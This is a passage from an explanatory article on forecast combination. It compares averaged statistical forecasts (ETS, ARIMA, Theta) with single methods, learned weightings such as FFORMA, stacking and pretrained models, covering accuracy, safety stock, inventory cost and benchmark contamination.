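One week ahead, ARIMA's error was more than twice that of ETS, although the two were nearly equal on a typical forecast. A few ARIMA forecasts must have been very wrong, and they made the mean worse than ETS alone. They did not distort the median, which had the lowest error. At three and five weeks, without such failures, the mean and the median were within about 1% of each other. Barrow and Kourentzes say the median beat everything at all three horizons, but in their own figures MAPA was very slightly better at five weeks.

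Combined forecasts also had errors closer to a normal distribution than single methods did, and the variance of those errors grew less between the fitting period and the test period. Even so, for most combinations the errors passed a normality test on only around 40% of products, so the textbook formula's assumption of normal errors usually fails.

The next table gives the one-week safety stock for a 95% service level, again scaled by average sales. "Formula" assumes normal errors, "past errors" uses the 95th percentile of the errors in the fitting period, and "needed" is the stock that would have given 95% service in the test period.

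| Method | Formula | Past errors | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| ARIMA | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Theta | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| MAPA | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Mean of six | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Median of six | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.13 |

Barrow and Kourentzes conclude that combinations need less safety stock on average than single methods. The group averages support this, but only because the single methods include the naive forecast, which needed 1.65. The other five single methods averaged 1.19, while the 13 combinations averaged 1.23, or 1.19 after dropping one weighting rule that failed badly. The simple mean needed the same stock as ETS, and the median needed 3% less.

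They also argue that past errors are a reliable guide to the stock needed for combinations but not for single methods. The difference is small here, as past errors fell short of the requirement by 3% for the mean and the median, 4% for ETS, Theta and MAPA, and 7% for ARIMA. Replacing the formula with past errors raised the safety stock by 11% to 13% for every method in the table, a much larger change than switching from ETS to an average.

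### Accuracy gains that don't reach the warehouse

A forecast also affects how much a company orders each month. Under a common policy, the company orders enough to bring its stock, including deliveries on the way, up to the forecast demand over the lead time plus safety stock. With a constant safety stock, each order equals the latest demand plus the change in forecast lead-time demand. Suppose sales are steady at 100 a month and the lead time is three months. If ETS switches from a flat forecast to one rising by 5 a month, forecast demand over the lead time goes from 300 to 330, and the company orders 130 units although sales haven't changed. If the company uses the simple average of ETS and two other models whose forecasts stay flat, it orders 110.

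In *The inventory performance of forecasting methods*, Petropoulos, Wang and Disney (2019) simulated this policy on the 334 monthly industry series from M3, with lead times of up to 12 months and service targets of 90%, 95% and 99%. They began with 36 months of data and reforecast every month. They compared 11 methods, including the simple average of automatic ETS and ARIMA. The combined stock score averages holding cost, variability of orders and service level, each relative to the other methods, and lower is better. The two middle columns give variances at a 12-month lead time, as multiples of the variance of monthly demand.

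| Method | MASE | Error in total demand over lead time | Month-to-month change in forecast | Combined stock score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 0.851 | 97.3 | 29.2 | 0.991 |
| ARIMA | 0.880 | 84.1 | 21.9 | 1.004 |
| Average of ETS and ARIMA | 0.827 | 87.3 | 24.9 | 0.962 |
| Single exponential smoothing | 0.865 | 81.0 | 22.7 | 0.976 |
| Theta | 0.862 | 94.0 | 29.3 | 0.952 |
| MAPA | 0.832 | 71.9 | 11.3 | 0.930 |

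The average of ETS and ARIMA had the lowest MASE of all 11 methods, 3% below ETS and 6% below ARIMA, in line with the gains on the full M3 set. It ranked third on the stock score, behind MAPA and Theta. It scored 3% better than ETS and 4% better than ARIMA, but the differences between it and ETS, ARIMA and single exponential smoothing were not statistically significant.

At the 12-month lead time, ARIMA alone would have been a better choice than the average for setting stock levels, even though its MASE was the worst in the table. MASE measures the typical size of each month's error, but safety stock depends on the error in the total over the lead time, where errors with the same sign add up and large ones count more. By the safety stock formula, replacing ETS with the average cuts safety stock by about 5%, and replacing it with ARIMA by about 7%. MAPA, itself a combination, did best because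 its forecasts changed little from month to month.

Averaging did not remove the upward bias. ETS forecasts were too high by 2.7% on average, ARIMA forecasts by 3.7%, and the averaged forecasts by 3.2%. Every method fell short of its service target, which Petropoulos and colleagues attribute to using a formula that assumes normal errors when the errors were skewed.

The combined score gives equal weight to its three parts, but 1,000 random changes to the weights barely altered the ranking. The data are a bigger limitation, because only 256 of the series clearly record sales, shipments or production, and many are industry totals, which are smoother than the demand for a single product. The simulation also assumes that customers wait when stock runs out and that suppliers can always deliver.

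### Organisations that average routinely

There is little published evidence from routine use. The closest case is the Google team's system, which made tens of thousands of forecasts at least weekly, for quantities such as search queries, revenue and YouTube viewing. Its pool included exponential smoothing, ARIMA, STL and Theta models, growth curves and custom models. For each week, the program dropped forecasts that failed basic checks and took a trimmed mean of the rest. The team ignored the models' recent accuracy because they expected the conditions behind the data to keep changing.

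Tassone and Rohani say that their combined forecast was usually the most accurate or close to it across many series, but they publish no comparison with the individual models. Their one worked example forecasts Turkish electricity demand for 30 months from mid-2006. The weekly forecasts had a mean absolute percentage error of 1.9%, but that figure leaves out the period after the recession hit in autumn 2008, when the forecast went wrong. Their post shows that a large company trusted such an average and found it practical, but not how much accuracy or money the average gained.

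*Large-scale enterprise revenue forecasting in action* reports that Bosch also uses a combined forecast in production, to predict company revenue. That forecast combines neural networks, so it provides little evidence about averaging ETS, ARIMA and STL-ETS. Neither company reports whether moving from a single model to an average changed its costs or decisions.

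## Averages of statistical methods against learned combinations and pretrained models

ETS, ARIMA and STL-ETS are each fitted only to the series they forecast. A company with thousands of series can also draw on its other series, either by training a model to weight the methods or by using one large model for every series. An average can beat all its members and still lose to such a model, so the two comparisons need separate evidence.

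### Learning weights from the features of a series

FFORMA, the feature-based method that came second in M4, learns its weights from many series at once. Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *FFORMA*, describe a training phase on a collection of series and a forecasting phase for new ones. The steps are:

1. Hold back the last observations of each training series and compute features of the rest, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality.
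2. Fit nine methods, including the naive forecast, ETS, ARIMA and Theta, to the earlier part and measure their errors on the part held back.
3. Train XGBoost, a decision-tree program similar to LightGBM, to turn the features into one score per method.
4. For a new series, compute the features, convert the scores into weights, and take the weighted average of the nine forecasts.

The conversion in step 4 is a softmax, as *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022) explains. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so scores of 1, 0.5 and −1 become weights of 57%, 35% and 8%.

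In training, FFORMA minimises the weighted average of the methods' errors rather than the error of the weighted forecast, according to the pseudocode in *Improving Accuracy Without Losing Interpretability* (2022). If one method is 10 too high and another 10 too low, equal weights give a perfect forecast, but the training criterion is 10 whatever the weights. FFORMA therefore learns which methods suit which kind of series, but its training doesn't reward combining methods whose errors cancel. *Forecasting large collections of time series* (2023) describes a later version that uses the diversity of the methods' forecasts in place of features of the series.

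FFORMA's OWA in M4 was 0.838. *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022) reports that this is 14% below the OWA of an equal-weight average of the same nine methods, which implies that the average scored about 0.97. That is barely better than Naive2 and worse than ETS or ARIMA alone, so the average was a weak benchmark. FFORMA's OWA was only 2.6% below that of Shaub's equal-weight average of three methods (0.860) and 1.2% below that of Petropoulos and Svetunkov's median of four (0.848).

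Learning the weights removes the need to choose a good pool by hand. *FRANS* (2022) reports that FFORMA was about 10% more accurate than selecting one model, and that removing any one of its methods reduced accuracy by less than 1%. But some of FFORMA's features can't be computed for short series, and a company with fifty products has too few series to train on, so it would have to use a model trained on other data.

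According to *FFORMPP*, FFORMA had a MASE of 2.11 on M4's weekly series, against 2.36 for the overall winner and 2.16 for the third-placed entry. *An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020) presents a method specifically for weekly data and calls simple averaging very competitive.

### Stacking

Stacking means training a second model on the forecasts of other models. Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025) compared 33 ways of combining forecasts on 50 data sets with about 90,000 series in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*. They combined 11 models: the seasonal naive forecast, ETS, a version of Theta, five neural networks, two models built from decision trees, and Chronos-Bolt, a pretrained model. To train the combinations, they refitted the models at five successive points in time and recorded their forecasts for the period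 after each.

Their most elaborate method, multi-layer stacking, trains 14 combinations and then combines those. The table gives errors relative to the median of all the models. The quantile columns give errors across nine points of the forecast distribution, and the last quantile column leaves out the five strongest models. The time is the median per data set for point forecasts, excluding the time to fit the models.

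| Combination | MASE | Quantile error | Quantile error, six models | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all models | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 s |
| One model, chosen on past errors | 1.026 | 1.001 | 1.058 | 1 s |
| Weights calculated from past errors | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.994 | 1 s |
| Learned linear weights | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.978 | 5 s |
| Learned nonlinear combination | 1.033 | 1.011 | 1.002 | 6 s |
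| Multi-layer stacking | 0.954 | 0.945 | 0.947 | 443 s |

Learned linear weights beat the median by 2.5% on point forecasts. This is consistent with the forecast combination puzzle because each weight was estimated from far more data than a single series provides. The best linear version for point forecasts gave each model one weight for the whole data set. By Elliott and Liao's rule, estimating weights for 11 models can add 28% to the error variance with 36 past errors, but only 0.3% with 3,600 errors from many series, although correlated errors from the same dates count for less.

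The simple median still beat the single chosen model on point forecasts. It had the lowest error on 7 of the 50 data sets, compared with 3 for linear weights and 17 for multi-layer stacking. Averaging matters most when no outstanding model is available. When Bosch and colleagues removed the five strongest models, including Chronos-Bolt, choosing one model became 5.8% worse than taking the median.

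The gains from stacking may be smaller for a typical business. Bosch and colleagues kept only series at least eight times as long as the forecast horizon, so a 12-month forecast needs eight years of data. Only three of the data sets are monthly or quarterly. The linear row also shows the best of 18 linear variants on the test data, while the median was chosen over only one alternative, the mean, so the comparison slightly favors linear weights.

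Multi-layer stacking usually came first or second on the 39 data sets where the 14 combinations performed similarly. It tended to do worse on the other 11, where the combinations' results differed widely. Bosch and colleagues suspect that the final layer had too little data to learn which combination was most reliable.

### Whether the statistical average still beats its members

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compares Petropoulos and Svetunkov's four-method combination with single automatic methods and pretrained models on 100 forecasting tasks. Pretrained models are large neural networks trained once on a huge collection of series, which then forecast a new series without being fitted to it. The table gives each method's MASE relative to the seasonal naive forecast, as a geometric mean over the tasks. The win rate is how often a method beat another method on the same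 task.

| Method | Relative MASE | Win rate | Seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 0.977 | 33% | 3.5 |
| Theta | 0.890 | 33% | 3.3 |
| ARIMA | 0.884 | 36% | 20.1 |
| Four statistical methods combined | 0.836 | 48% | 146.9 |
| Chronos-Bolt, pretrained | 0.735 | 61% | 0.3 |
| TiRex, pretrained | 0.700 | 77% | 0.2 |
| Chronos-2, pretrained | 0.645 | 87% | 0.8 |

The combination's error was 5% lower than ARIMA's and 14% lower than ETS's. ARIMA had slightly lower quantile error, although the combination still won more often. The combination took more than six hours on four tasks, and Shchur and colleagues gave it the seasonal naive score on those. ARIMA also ran out of time on four tasks.

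In *Foundation or Formula?*, the plain average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA also beat each of its members on monthly M4 series, with an OWA of 0.868 against 0.891 for ARIMA, 0.900 for ETS and 0.926 for Theta.

In the same paper's simulations of 7,200 series from nine known processes, the average was the most accurate method in only 2 of 36 settings, while ARIMA was the most accurate in 10. The researchers had predicted that the average would beat every member. The result is weaker evidence against averaging than it seems, because an ARIMA model describes the expected value correctly for five of the nine processes, and averaging can't improve on a correct model. Where the seasonal pattern drifted, the average did worse mainly because of Theta, which assumes a fixed pattern.

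### Against pretrained models

In *fev-bench*, Chronos-2's error was 23% lower than the statistical combination's. The earlier benchmark *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) included ETS, ARIMA and Theta only as single methods, so it couldn't have shown such a gap. On its monthly data, ARIMA had the lowest error on one of the two measures, and the pretrained model TimesFM had the lowest on the other.

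The gap in *fev-bench* depends a lot on the kind of data. Only 13 of the 100 tasks are monthly or quarterly, and many are hourly or finer. To save time, Shchur and colleagues limited the statistical methods to the latest 1,000 observations and a seasonal period of at most 200. A series recorded every five minutes has 288 observations a day, so the methods could not model its daily cycle. Weighting each frequency equally reduced Chronos-2's lead over the combination on quantile error from 34% to 27%. Chronos-2 can also use extra variables such as prices and promotions, which cut its quantile error by about 10% on the 42 tasks with variables that change over time.

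On monthly M4 data the gap is much smaller, with the pretrained models' OWAs 0.7% to 1.5% below the three-method average's. *Foundation or Formula?* gives 0.855 for TiRex, 0.860 for Chronos-2 and 0.862 for TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026. FFORMA beat them all with 0.831. The researchers then repeated the forecasts using only the most recent part of each history, and the table gives the resulting MASE.

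| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 | Last 96 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.966 |
| ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Theta | 1.150 | 1.011 | 1.003 | 1.006 |
| Average of the three | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |

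The average beat each of its members at every history length. With four or more years of data, it was within about 1.5% of the pretrained models. With two years, TiRex was 6% better than the average.

Missed seasonality explains much of the loss on short histories. With 24 monthly observations, automatic ETS and ARIMA almost never choose a seasonal model, even when the series is strongly seasonal. On two-year series simulated from a seasonal ETS model, automatic ETS had a MASE of 3.03, against 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. Averaging these forecasts can't restore a seasonal pattern that they all leave out. STL-ETS estimates a seasonal pattern without first testing whether it justifies the extra parameters, so it might help once there are slightly more than two years of data, but the study didn't include it.

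With longer histories, the advantage can reverse. On simulated series from a seasonal ARIMA model with at least four years of data, ARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's.

### Computing cost and licences

In *Foundation or Formula?*, fitting Theta, ETS and ARIMA to an eight-year monthly series took 2.5 seconds on one processor core, 95% of it spent on ARIMA. Fitting them for a thousand products would take 41 minutes on one core, or about three and a half minutes on 12. TimesFM-3 would forecast the same products in 47 seconds on a processor running 12 threads, or 25 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

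Computation is not a serious obstacle for either approach in monthly forecasts of a few thousand products. The statistical average becomes slow to compute with millions of series or with the long, high-frequency series in *fev-bench*. Licences may matter more, because the released weights of TimesFM-3 are for non-commercial use only, whereas Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 allow commercial use. When a forecast looks wrong, a forecaster can also inspect the trend and seasonal terms of an ETS model, but cannot do the same with a pretrained model of 330 million parameters.

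### Whether pretrained models have seen the test data

Pretrained models and benchmarks both draw on public data, so a model may have been trained on the test series or on related series covering the same dates. In a 2025 audit cited in *Foundation or Formula?*, Meyer and colleagues found that only about 6% of 401 evaluation data sets had never appeared in the training data of any of 22 pretrained models. *It's TIME* (2026), which introduces its own benchmark, adds that overlap is harder to spot in columns of numbers than in text.

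Estimates of how much pretraining contamination helps vary widely. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared rain gauges in Chronos's training files with nearby gauges outside them, over the same years. The gauges in the files were slightly harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, the largest advantage consistent with the data was about 5% of the model's own error measure. They estimate that each day of these records appeared only about once in Chronos's training. When they planted exact copies of series in the training data of several models, most models needed 8 to 80 repetitions before the benefit was detectable. They also describe an earlier experiment by Meyer and colleagues, in which training on related series from the same dates changed a small model's error by about 12%.

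A 5% advantage would explain little of Chronos-2's 23% lead in *fev-bench*, but would be more than enough to reverse the ranking on monthly M4 data. The rain-gauge result covers one family of models and one kind of data, so neither conclusion is firm. Shchur and colleagues, several of whom also developed Chronos-2, rely on developers to declare overlapping tasks and replace a model's scores on those tasks with Chronos-Bolt's. Chronos-2 has no declared overlap, and dropping the ten affected tasks left the model ranking unchanged.

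Testing on data from after a model's release rules out memorised answers. *Foundation or Formula?* did this with 101 monthly US economic series, forecasting January 2025 to June 2026. ARIMA had the lowest MASE, at 0.540, followed by the three-method average and TiRex at 0.556 and TimesFM-3 at 0.607. TiRex and Chronos-2 came out during that period, so the test strictly rules out memorisation only for the older models and for TimesFM-3, whose documented training data end in 2023. None of these differences was statistically significant, and all the series share the same 18 months. TimesFM-3 did worse on a few series where it extended a recent movement too far, such as the interest-rate cuts of 2024.

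*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) points out that a model tested on a later period is still familiar with the type of data. That familiarity is a legitimate advantage for a company only if its own series resemble the training data. *Impermanent* (2026) goes beyond a single later test by scoring forecasts continuously, each issued before the outcome exists. Its first version covers only software development activity on GitHub.

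The average can also include a pretrained model. On M4 monthly series with full histories, TimesFM-3 and the three-method average had the same MASE, 0.929. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, averaging them with equal weights would give an RMSE about 2.5% lower than either had alone. The closest test is in a study by Bosch and colleagues, which took the median of forecasts from ETS, Theta, Chronos-Bolt and other learned models. The median's MASE was 2.5% lower than that of the single model chosen on past errors.
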